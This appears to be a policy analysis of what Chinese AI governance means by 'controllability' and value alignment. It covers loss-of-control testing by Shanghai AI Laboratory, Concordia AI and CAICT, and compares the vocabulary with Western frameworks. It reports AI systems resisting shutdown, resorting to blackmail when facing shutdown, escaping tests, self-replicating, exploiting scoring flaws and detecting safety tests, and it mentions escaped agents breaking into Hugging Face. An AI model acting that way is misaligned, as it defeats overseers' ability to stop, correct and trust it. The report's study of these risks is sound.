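The sceptic's argument is weakest when it infers what "controllable" means from what officials prioritise. Police may issue far more fines for illegal parking than for dangerous driving because parked cars are easier to catch, but that doesn't mean they use "safe driving" to mean legal parking. To show what "controllable" means, the sceptic needs examples of officials using the word for content. The best example is the passage on guardrails in Framework 2.0, where TC260 refers to the "controllability" of generated content. This shows that the word can be used that way, but one passage cannot show that this is its main meaning.

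### The case for AI behaviour

The strongest evidence that controllability is aimed at AI behaviour is that Chinese authorities worry about failures that no content filter would detect, because they can occur without a model producing any text a censor would object to. In its text box on models that disabled shutdown scripts or escaped from tests, TC260 lists three possible consequences: safety constraints stop working, models evade human intervention, and models abuse their system permissions.

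The agent policy of May 2026 is also about actions, since it gives users the final say over what an agent does. The planned mandatory standard for agents would go further by binding companies. Officials have also spoken explicitly about the danger of AI escaping effective human oversight, and the Singapore broadcaster CNA concludes that the authorities regard it as "serious enough to plan for".

Planning for a danger does not show how much the authorities care about it. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it considered this unlikely in the near term. The ranking counts against the idea that runaway AI is the central concern of Chinese policy. But it is weak evidence of how the authorities view agents that exceed their permissions,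 because those failures are already happening.

The third framework adds new dangers but still covers content. CCTV News reported that the new edition promotes "content identification" alongside safety testing and traceability, so that risks can be seen and managed.

Recent official writing therefore better supports the reading that controllability is aimed at AI behaviour, while what companies have had to prove better supports the reading that it is aimed at political content. Both readings can be true. The case for the content reading would be considerably weaker if a mandatory standard for agents tested whether operators can interrupt them, because the state would then be enforcing control over behaviour too.

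### How Framework 3.0 uses the two words

The wording of Framework 3.0 is more direct evidence of what controllability means than enforcement is. In the Chinese text from the preface to the entry on autonomous cyberattacks on page 8 of 48, *kekong* ("controllable") and *shikong* ("loss of control") each appear three times, counting headings and the noun *kekongxing* (可控性, "controllability") but not the contents page. Each use is sorted by what TC260 names as the object of control in the same sentence or, if it names none there, in the same paragraph.

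| What is under control | *Kekong* | *Shikong* |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of AI systems | 1: "operational controllability" of AI (text box on unexpected behaviour) | 3: heading of principle 1.5; agent behaviour (1.5); a single robot or other unit (2.2.2(d)) |
| Risk within a regulatory arrangement | 1: sandboxes and similar mechanisms (1.1) | 0 |
| Not specified | 1: "safe and controllable" (preface) | 0 |
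| Content | 0 | 0 |
| Technology supply | 0 | 0 |

Four of the six uses concern the behaviour of AI systems. These include the heading of principle 1.5, "preventing loss of control", which does not specify what must be kept under control, but the paragraph below it discusses agents and ends with human control. A stricter reading could treat the heading as unspecified, leaving three. The phrase "safe and controllable" in the preface could also be read as covering political content. Even if both unspecified uses counted as political content, they would make up only a third of the total.

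In these pages, TC260 warns twice that models may produce "illegal information" (违法信息), once because of malicious instructions and once because of bad training data, but it does not call either case a loss of control. The entry on supply, which covers export controls and foreign technology monopolies, also contains neither *kekong* nor *shikong*.

The count is biased, however, because it stops before the part of the framework where content matters most. OhmyNews reports that the edition also covers illegal information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" (attempts to manipulate how people think) and "information cocoons" (in which personal choices and algorithms together close people off from other views). These topics come later in the document, as do the countermeasures and appendices. A count of those pages could find *kekong* applied to content, as it was in Framework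 2.0. In the heading of section 4.3, TC260 calls for a "controllable" sandbox, which applies the word to a regulatory arrangement.

Even with this bias, the count is hard to reconcile with the claim that "controllable" is simply a code word for political obedience. The first eight pages of the TC260 document have two obvious places where illegal output could have been called a loss of control, but the term is used for agents and robots instead.

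### The party's own control

Sheehan and Singer offer the third reading. They list among the party's fears both threats to its ability to control the information environment and the risk that AI could escape human, "and therefore the party's", control. On this reading, censorship and emergency stops both serve to keep the party in control.

Human control of an AI system is necessary for party control but not sufficient. The party governs the companies and engineers who run AI systems in China, so a system that no human can stop is also beyond the party's reach. But someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer has complete control of it, and can use it to write banned pamphlets beyond the party's reach. This would explain why the same regulator asks for both stop mechanisms and content filters.

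Some official and semi-official texts fit this reading. According to China Daily, the Shanghai researcher Wang Yingchun wrote on the CAC's website that Framework 2.0 aims to guard national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, apparently seeing no need to separate the safety of the state from that of humanity. The May policy on agents opens in a similar way. In the newsletter Sinocism's translation, the agencies say that agents are changing production, daily life and "models of social governance", a phrase that in Chinese policy usually refers to how the authorities manage society.

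The third reading is weak because it can explain almost anything. It attributes rules on speech to a fear of losing control of speech, and rules on agents to a fear of losing control of agents. But most governments want to prevent both illegal content and dangerous machines, and need no special motive to do so. The reading can be tested only in cases where human control and party control differ.

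The user's final say over agents is one such place. The agencies gave users final authority in general, which the party would have little reason to want if it cared only about its own power. They kept filing and recall powers for sensitive sectors and key industries. This division partly supports the third reading, since the state keeps the most power where it has the most at stake, but it would also be a sensible way to regulate hospitals and power stations for ordinary safety reasons.

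### Four test cases

Four cases distinguish the readings more clearly than general statements do. The table shows whether each system counts as controllable under each reading and how the Chinese authorities treat it.

| Case | Content reading | Behaviour reading | Party-control reading | Official treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives a banned answer but stops on command | No | Yes | No | Binding content rules |
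| Politically compliant agent acts outside its permissions | Yes | No | No, if the stakes are high | Guidance; mandatory standard in preparation |
| Companion app on which a teenager has come to depend | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Binding rule, with a ban on AI partners for minors |
| Chinese open-weight model run abroad | Only if its trained limits survive | Yes, for whoever runs it | No | General support; voluntary safety advice |

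The first case, the chatbot, favours the sceptic. The company can stop the chatbot at any moment, but it is still in trouble with the CAC because stopping the service does not make the answer lawful. An advocate of the behaviour reading can reply that the company broke a rule about speech, not one about controllability. This keeps the behaviour reading of "controllability" intact, but the advocate has to concede that the state punishes an unlawful answer more readily than a broken stop command.

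The party-control reading needs care here. The authorities can order the company to withdraw the chatbot, so they still control the service even after a banned answer, but they have lost control over one piece of information, which may already be spreading in screenshots. This may be why the rules place so much emphasis on checking answers before release.

TC260 treats the abuse of identities and permissions as a risk of agents and names "loss of control of agent behaviour" as a prominent risk to prevent. This would cover a logistics company's agent that never discusses politics but uses a colleague's password to reroute a shipment. If controllability concerned only political content, as the sceptic claims, that agent would count as perfectly controllable. The sceptic's definition therefore fails on the kind of case that Framework 3.0 emphasises.

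This case also counts against the party-control reading. A misdirected shipment of furniture does not threaten party rule, yet the May policy covers ordinary agents as well as those in sensitive sectors. Concern for businesses and their customers explains that broad coverage better. The party would care much more about controlling the same agent if it worked for a railway or a government office.

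The third case, a companion app, fits neither side of the dispute. Suppose the app plays a devoted partner to a lonely fifteen-year-old. It says nothing political, stays within its permissions and closes when the teenager closes it. Yet it falls under China's binding companion rule, which AI Safety in China describes in its headline as a ban on AI partners for minors.

Here the authorities are worried about the app's influence over a person. Sheehan and Singer note that Framework 2.0 already warned of growing emotional dependence on AI systems that imitate people. In Framework 3.0, TC260 extends the concern to robots. The framework's entry on human-machine interaction warns of emotional dependence and manipulation, psychological harm, and accidents for which nobody is clearly responsible. The entry does not use the term *shikong*, even though a user who cannot stop talking to a machine has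 lost control in an everyday sense.

The companion rule weakens the claim that binding rules are about political content. It gives little support to the view that they are about AI behaviour, because the app does what its makers intended. Protecting children explains the rule without any theory about the party, so it is a simpler explanation than social stability, which a defender of the party-control reading might cite.

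In a real example of the fourth case, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents. Outlook India reports that more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work.

Whoever runs such a model abroad can stop it, so it remains under human control, but neither Z.AI nor the CAC can stop it. The Interim Measures also do not apply abroad. The model may still have some content limits, since a developer can train refusals into the weights, but users may be able to remove them. The filters around a Chinese chatbot service are not part of the model, so they do not apply when someone else runs it.

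Sheehan and Singer found that the Chinese government has generally supported open-source models, even though TC260 warned in Framework 2.0 that they would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". A party that feared every loss of its own control would be expected to oppose them. According to the law scholar Wen Yuheng, in the state television interview published by China Daily, version 3.0 calls for stronger management of open-source safety and of the supply chain. This is much less restrictive than forbidding companies to release their weights.

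Presumably the authorities accept this loss of control because they value the spread of Chinese models more highly. Open weights also give China control over its supply of models, since it does not depend on a foreign company for those its own developers publish. The party-control reading is tenable if it means that the party weighs its control against other goals, but not if it means that the party always puts control first.

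In these cases, the meaning of *kekong* is closer to control of AI behaviour, while enforcement has been closer to control of political content. The party-control reading explains why officials see no conflict between the two, but it is least convincing for office agents, companion apps and open weights, where the authorities have either acted beyond the party's interest or tolerated a loss of control.

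### What "value alignment" means

Value alignment raises the same dispute, because the term could mean training a system to do what its user intends, to follow ethical principles or to keep to official values.

Following a user's intentions, acting ethically and keeping to official values can require different behaviour. If a user asks an agent for the cheapest train ticket and it buys a faster, more expensive one, it has failed to follow the user's intention, but ethics and official values have little bearing on the mistake. If a shopkeeper asks for fake customer reviews, a model that only follows intentions will write them, while an ethical model should refuse. A model that keeps to official values should also refuse, since honesty is one of the twelve core socialist values. If a student asks for a frank account of a banned historical subject, answering would follow the student's intention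 and, on most accounts, be ethical, but the official limits require a refusal.

In Framework 3.0, TC260 uses different terms for different problems. It describes an agent's misreading of what its user wants as "deviations in understanding intent" (意图理解偏差) and does not mention alignment. It describes training that fails to make a model internalise safety rules as insufficient "safety alignment" (安全对齐). It mentions the alignment of a model's values (价值观对齐) in the entry on training data, where false or biased material can lead to less accurate, less credible or even illegal output.

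This entry does not support reading value alignment as obedience to the user, because TC260 would count illegal text as a failure even if it was exactly what the user asked for. The entry leaves open whether the values are ethical or official. Accuracy and freedom from bias are goals that an ethicist anywhere could accept, but "illegal information" depends on Chinese law, which bans incitement to overthrow the socialist system as well as pornography and incitement to terrorism.

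The vocabulary does not show whether controllability is aimed at AI behaviour or at political content. The Chinese word for "values" in this entry, *jiazhiguan* (价值观), is also the last part of the phrase for "core socialist values", but it is the ordinary word for anyone's values. The appendix on trustworthy AI also leaves this unclear, at least in China Daily's account of Framework 2.0, which mentions value alignment and human control together without saying whose values the model should have.

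In China, the Interim Measures require providers of AI services to the public to uphold the core socialist values, so a company cannot adopt ethical standards that conflict with them. This makes no difference where ethics and official values agree, as with fake reviews. A foreign company that builds on a Chinese open-weight model is free to retrain it on other values, but it would first have to find out which refusals came from concern for safety and which from politics, since the same training method can produce both.

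Chinese scholars also use a broader definition. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue of Southeast University describe value alignment as the use of technical means to keep AI systems consistent with human values, and call it the dominant approach in the ethical governance of AI. People disagree about values, so someone still has to choose which ones count as "human values".

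Sun and Wang worry about a different problem, that AI may reshape the values of the people it is supposed to follow. They call this "reverse value alignment" and describe its three stages as value deception, the surrender of sovereignty and reverse colonisation. The companion app shows how the process might begin. If a teenager gradually adopts the app's view of what a good relationship is, the app will seem increasingly aligned with its user, even though it has not changed. A test that compares a model's answers with the user's opinions would count this as success.

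They propose to stop treating humans as the only subject and to rebuild AI ethics around a balance between two subjects, human and AI. This is hard to reconcile with TC260's demand that AI always remain under human control, which gives control to one side. A stop command would not solve the problem they describe either, because the teenager can close the app at any time but may no longer want to.

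## How Chinese laboratories and institutes test for loss of control

Developers need to know which test results should make them stop. TC260's Framework 2.0 recommends regular tests for loss of control but does not legally require them. Since July 2025, a state-backed laboratory and a safety group have proposed thresholds for such tests. Both have also published measurements of Chinese models, while the companies that build the models have published much less.

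### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. "Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Adoption is voluntary, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as an example for developers to adopt.

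The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add safeguards and oversight before going further. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on further development or public release.

A model can cross one of the framework's lines even if it has no customers. This is an improvement on TC260's five grades, which could give a low grade to a very capable model still in the laboratory. Developers who follow the framework assess a model at three stages. Before training, they predict its abilities from scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its performance. They then test it before release and monitor it afterwards.

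The laboratory's first set of evaluations, also from July 2025, covered seven areas. Three of them bear most directly on loss of control:

- strategic deception, such as a model that hides its abilities during a test
- uncontrolled AI research and development, in which agents change themselves in unsafe ways
- self-replication, in which a model sets up a complete working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision

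The other four are cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, and collusion between agents to cheat people out of money or information.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides the risk of self-replication into the environment, the threat source and the capability. For a company's coding agent, the capability might be installing software on a new server. The environment includes whether the network lets the agent reach such a server and whether the agent holds a password. The threat source is whatever would lead the agent to copy itself, such as a badly specified goal that rewards it for staying online.

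This division helps a company that runs its own model, because it can reduce the risk by closing the network without changing the model. It helps much less with open-weight models, because the developer doesn't control the networks on which other people run them and can work only on the model's abilities and training.

### The laboratory's results of February 2026

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 models available by the end of January 2026. Eight of them, including six open models, came from six Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). The other five came from American companies. The table of models doesn't include any from DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers.

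| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Can a little flawed training data make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects? | Yes, 1 to 5 percent was enough |
| Does reducing the share of flawed data make the model more honest? | Measurably, but only slightly |
| Do agents that build up their own memory and tools acquire unsafe habits? | Yes, they continued to exploit flaws in how their work was scored and to reuse unsafe tools |
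| Do written safety reminders prevent this? | Only superficially |
| Do agents become less safe by interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents? | Apparently not |

The first result suggests that a dataset could pass the check in China's chatbot standard and still contain enough flawed examples to make a model dishonest. If a company trains a model further on 10,000 examples, 100 to 500 flawed ones (1 to 5 percent) could be enough. Under the standard, a company's training data can pass when up to 4 percent of a hand-checked sample contains one of the 31 listed risks. The two percentages measure different things, because the standard mainly covers illegal or harmful content, while the laboratory studied data that teaches a model to behave badly.

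The finding on reminders supports Hu Naying's argument that instructions to a model cannot replace external limits. It also makes the results on agents more worrying, since writing a warning into the prompt is the easiest safeguard and probably the one companies try first.

The laboratory's tests of self-changing agents address a small part of the fear that humans could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the July 2025 World AI Conference reports that Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, gave this warning. Laboratories can already measure whether an agent saves a bad shortcut in its memory, but such an agent is far from the AI Zheng described.

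For self-replication, Liu and colleagues added a scenario in which resources are short and the model is under constant threat of termination, to see whether models would grab resources or act to survive. The scenario closely matches two steps in TC260's account of AI escaping control, acquiring outside resources and self-copying. According to the review *AI Deception* (2025), earlier studies had found that AI systems have the abilities needed to replicate on their own. The review adds that deception makes replication more feasible, because a model can conceal its abilities.

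Liu and colleagues also found that in hacking exercises the models solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and rarely recovered from their own mistakes. That was reassuring in February, but such results apply only to the models of the time, and five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI tries to solve this problem by repeating its measurements. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 leading developers, Chinese and foreign, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarizes the platform's first report, which covers the third quarter of 2025. The highest loss-of-control index reached by any model rose by 50 percent in a year, more than the highest index in any other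 area.

This figure reflects the riskiest model, not the average. A new model scoring 60 against a previous record of 40 would raise the record by 50 percent even if every other model stayed the same. Grok, made by the American company xAI, showed a sharp increase in loss-of-control risk, so the record is weak evidence about Chinese models in particular. The indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked and then fell, but the summary reports this only for cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas.

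Part of the loss-of-control score measures honesty. On the MASK benchmark, only four models scored above 80 points and 30 percent scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions to the people supervising it. The measure is indirect, because a model could answer every question honestly and still ignore a stop command.

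Concordia AI's later reports are more pessimistic. In May 2026, it announced that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating. China's rules may partly explain this difference in Chinese models, since a company has to show that its chatbot refuses forbidden questions but not that it is honest with its overseers. On 19 July the group launched a second version of the platform, and on 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Such a large increase so soon after a new version may partly reflect a change of method, but newer models are also much more capable.

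All these scores are reliable only if models behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the independent laboratory Neo Research found that Chinese models are learning to recognise such tests and adjust their behaviour. The article notes that few independent laboratories test Chinese models systematically, because most safety-testing infrastructure was developed around OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This makes it hard for outsiders to check the good results that developers report for their own models.

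### CAICT's benchmark and its borrowed evidence

CAICT runs the main state-backed tests. It works with more than 30 organisations through the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). CAICT's benchmark contains over a million test items. The first version covered legal red lines, data security and social ethics, and CAICT added frontier risks in 2026.

CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance gave its own figures for false output, which were more than 10 percent of answers from language models and more than 30 percent from models that also handle images or other media. It relied on American evidence for resistance to shutdown, citing tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs when it faced shutdown.

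The o3 result also shows why the number of runs matters. If a model refuses to shut down 7 percent of the time, a developer who runs the test only 20 times has about a 23 percent chance of seeing no refusals (0.93^20). The developer might then honestly report that the model always obeys. With 100 runs, the chance of missing the problem falls below 0.1 percent. A rule requiring shutdown tests would therefore achieve little unless it also specified the number of runs.

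CAICT acknowledged that the industry has no agreed safety benchmark. Test methods, datasets and measures differ, so results from different institutions are hard to compare. CAICT listed refusal to shut down as a current control problem, but expected AI to surpass human intelligence or become self-aware only in the distant future.

ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has invited companies to register for the year's first batch of assessments. Companies can choose whether to take part, so those with problems to hide have less reason to register.

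### The industry's promises

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments, which CAICT had drafted through the AIIA. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also promised to deal promptly with the risks they found. The passages that Zhang and colleagues quote do not name any dangerous ability that would require a company to withhold a model.

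The July 2025 update came closer to frontier risk. Signatories are to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", but such abuse is a different danger from a model that resists its operator. Five more companies joined, and CAICT counted 22 signatories by January 2026. DeepSeek was absent from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

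The companies renewed these promises at a meeting of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describe the association, launched that February, as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its Chinese name is closer to "AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first. A network can bring companies together and speak for China abroad without testing models itself, and the association's part in the commitments was to convene the meeting.

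By CAICT's count, 18 signatory companies disclosed 43 practices in July 2025, including safety team structures, red-teaming methods and emergency arrangements. The disclosures describe company procedures but not how particular models performed, which outsiders need to know to judge whether a model might escape control. CAICT wants further testing, for example by third parties, to confirm that the disclosures are true.

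### Why so few developers publish results

Zhang and colleagues report that Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published the results of risk evaluations. Those three may not have tested for loss of control, since their evaluations could have covered other risks, such as weapons knowledge or discrimination.

Companies may test their models without publishing the results. DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but kept the results private. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a company found nothing alarming, found a problem and fixed it, or found a problem and released the model anyway.

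The Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI signed the commitments of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which required companies to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. None of the three has done so. In all, eight of the 20 signatories, including companies outside China, have not published such a framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave the Chinese companies lower grades for this. The grades below include those of Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, for comparison.

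| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ | D |
| Z.ai | D | D+ | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and France's Mistral, and concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, so its standards are demanding. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades also depend mainly on public documents and a survey, which neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered. The grades therefore measure a company's disclosures more reliably than its safety practices.

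According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), several people in the Chinese industry argued at the World AI Conference that American limits on computing power leave laboratories with fewer resources for testing. This is plausible for large evaluations, in which agents may have to run for hours. But the limits cannot explain why a company would withhold results it already has, as DeepSeek reportedly did, because publishing them takes almost no computing power.

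The Asia Society's own explanation is more convincing. It found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority of their own, while the authorities still focus on content. Such a company would test thoroughly for the 31 risks in the chatbot standard, because it needs the result to file its service, and do less about self-replication, which no regulator asks about. If this is right, a binding rule would change companies' behaviour faster than another voluntary commitment.

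### Emergency plans for catastrophic risk

Zhang and colleagues propose such a rule, to be built on China's system for handling disasters, which the government already applies to AI. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September TC260 issued its guide to generative AI emergencies, which covers ten kinds of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues think that China's existing measures mainly address harmful content and security problems. They are concerned with catastrophes, by which they mean events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

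They recommend "frontier safety policies", in which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The yellow and red lines work in a similar way. The proposal fits such policies, along with other measures, into the four phases of China's emergency system:

1. Prevention and preparedness: developers set thresholds, commit themselves to safeguards for each one, and agree on how to alert the authorities.
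2. Monitoring and early warning: developers test models regularly, and companies that rent out computing power watch for AI systems copying themselves.
3. Response and rescue: the developer suspends access to the model, and computing providers cut off the hardware it would need to spread.
4. Recovery and reconstruction: those involved investigate without seeking to punish anyone, revise their policies and rehearse for the next incident.

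Computing providers could remove a copy of a model from a rented server abroad, which the emergency measure in TC260's 2024 framework could not do. They would have to recognise the copy, and providers in other countries would have to cooperate.

China had a small test of its response to loss of control in early 2026, when the open-source agent OpenClaw spread rapidly through companies and local governments. CNCERT/CC warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. The authorities restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and the AIIA advised organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut them down at the first sign of abnormal behaviour. The response was quick, but users had chosen to install OpenClaw and could uninstall it, so the episode did not test what would happen if a system resisted.

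Zhang and colleagues propose making frontier safety policies binding through the filing process for public chatbots. Besides submitting the existing documents and passing the existing content tests, a company would have to keep a frontier safety policy, with several thresholds above its current model's abilities, and pass tests for catastrophic risk, perhaps those of Shanghai AI Laboratory. They cite the clause on self-copying AI in TC260's 2024 requirements for chatbots as a precedent.

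The proposal has weaknesses, some of which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Thresholds work only for dangers that people have foreseen and can measure. Companies that audit themselves may underreport, and government tests may become rigid. A company that sets its own thresholds could also place them so high that no model would reach them for years. Shared red lines would prevent this, but regulators would have to choose them, and CAICT says the industry cannot yet agree even on how to measure the risks.

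The proposal also does not cover models still being tested in the laboratory, because a company files a chatbot only when it is ready to offer it to the public. The May agent policy has the same gap. A safety policy written for an earlier model could cover that stage, but only if the regulator could check, before the next filing, that the developer was following it.

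## How the vocabulary compares with Western frameworks

Shanghai AI Laboratory tests Chinese models for much the same dangers as Western laboratories do, but official Chinese and Western lists of trustworthy AI properties use different terms. Most Chinese lists include controllability, while the best-known American and European lists and the OECD's list do not. Those lists have human oversight or a way to switch the system off instead, or no equivalent at all.

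### Three Western lists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. Like TC260's frameworks, it is voluntary. It gives seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

1. valid and reliable
2. safe
3. secure and resilient
4. accountable and transparent
5. explainable and interpretable
6. privacy-enhanced
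7. fair, with harmful bias managed

In NIST's framework, the closest concept to controllability falls under "safe". NIST notes that practical approaches to safety often include real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down a system, modify it or have a person intervene when it does not behave as expected.

Resilience, another possible Western counterpart to controllability, can work against control. NIST calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected events and keep functioning, or degrade gracefully when necessary. An agent that restarts itself after every crash is very resilient, but it may handle an engineer's stop command as a crash and restart.

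NIST comes closer to setting a duty where it says that organisations should have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate AI systems that perform inconsistently with their intended use, and should make clear who is responsible for using those mechanisms. As in the appendix to Framework 2.0, control here is something an organisation arranges.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, a month before the Beijing AI Principles. The group set seven requirements:

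1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

The experts put human oversight first and distinguished three forms of it. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision, though the experts thought this was often neither possible nor desirable. With a "human on the loop", people can intervene during design and monitor the system as it runs. A "human in command" oversees the system's overall activity and decides when, if ever, to use it. For an agent that pays invoices, the three forms might mean approving each payment, watching the payments go out, or deciding that the agent should not handle payments.

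The experts also proposed that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The Chinese lists don't include this trade-off. The experts' questions for developers include whether a stop button exists, and whether pressing it ends the whole operation, ends part of it or hands control to a person.

The OECD adopted five principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024:

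1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
3. transparency and explainability
4. robustness, security and safety
5. accountability

The revision added a passage to the fourth principle of the 2019 text, under which people should be able to override, repair or decommission an AI system safely if it risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. TC260 made a similar addition a year later, when it put human control into the principles of Framework 2.0.

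China is not a member of the OECD, but in June 2019 it endorsed the G20's AI principles, which were drawn from the OECD's list of that year and do not include the word "controllability". The same month, the Chinese science ministry's expert committee published its own principles, the fifth of which was "security and controllability". Chinese officials were evidently willing to accept a list without the word when negotiating with other countries.

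### Article 14 and the stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that triage emergency patients or assess creditworthiness, so the article would cover both the hospital and the bank in the earlier examples if they were in the EU.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

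The legislators also wanted overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The bank employee who approves hundreds of automated rejections an hour would probably fail that standard but might satisfy TC260's.

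The table shows what each document has in the place of controllability.

| Document | Nearest equivalent | What people should be able to do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (2023) | Part of "safe", second of seven | Shut down, modify or intervene | Voluntary |
| EU expert group (2019) | Human agency and oversight, first of seven | Oversee, stop, decide whether to use | Voluntary |
| OECD principles (2024) | Part of robustness, security and safety, fourth of five | Override, repair, decommission | Not legally binding |
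| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight, an article of its own | Override or reverse output; halt the system safely | Binding for high-risk systems once those rules apply |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Controllability itself | Intervene in how the system functions | Voluntary |
| Framework 3.0 | Preventing loss of control, fifth of five principles | Keep AI always under human control | Voluntary |

Controllability is not a uniquely Chinese idea, since the main international vocabulary standard defines it. Western drafters mostly chose terms for what people do, while the Chinese committees of 2019 chose a term for a property of the system. Neither kind of term is sufficient alone, because a company can appoint a diligent overseer for a system that does not respond to commands, or build a responsive system that nobody monitors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates both the design of the system and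 the abilities of the people overseeing it.

*Kekong* ("controllable") can cover political content or the supply of chips, but none of the Western lists uses its term for human control to cover either. Western governments use other terms for these concerns. The OECD added a clause on protecting the integrity of information in 2024, with a caveat about freedom of expression, and European politicians use "digital sovereignty" to discuss their concerns about American cloud companies. An English reader can tell roughly what kind of control "human oversight" means, but not what kind "controllable" means in a Chinese text.

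### Two Western definitions of loss of control

The European Commission received the final *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the voluntary code to help developers comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changes in the model's goals and power-seeking.

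The word "reliably" makes this definition demanding. OpenAI's o3 model was usually under control, but nobody could rely on being able to stop it, because it refused to shut down in 7 of the 100 runs that CAICT cited.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines "full loss of control" much more narrowly, as a situation in which regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The o3 runs are far from meeting this definition, since the testers could have ended the process themselves.

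Li Qiang's definition for Tsinghua CISS is broader than the Code's or the report's. A delivery robot that goes to the wrong street but stops on command is out of control only by Li's definition. If it sometimes ignores the stop command, the Code's definition begins to apply too. The report's definition would apply only if people could no longer catch the robot.

The Western definitions also exclude attackers taking over a system and the spread of weapons knowledge, both of which TC260 has called loss of control. A European regulator would call the first a cyberattack, and the Code treats the second as a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk. A British or French official could therefore agree to a Chinese proposal on "loss-of-control risks" thinking only of runaway systems, and later find that part of it concerns the use of AI in weapons-related fields.

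The documents differ less on self-awareness than they appear to. The Code mentions "self-reasoning", a model's capacity to reason about itself and its situation, including whether someone is testing it. Defenders of TC260 could claim that TC260 uses "self-awareness" in roughly this modest sense, which evaluators can test for.

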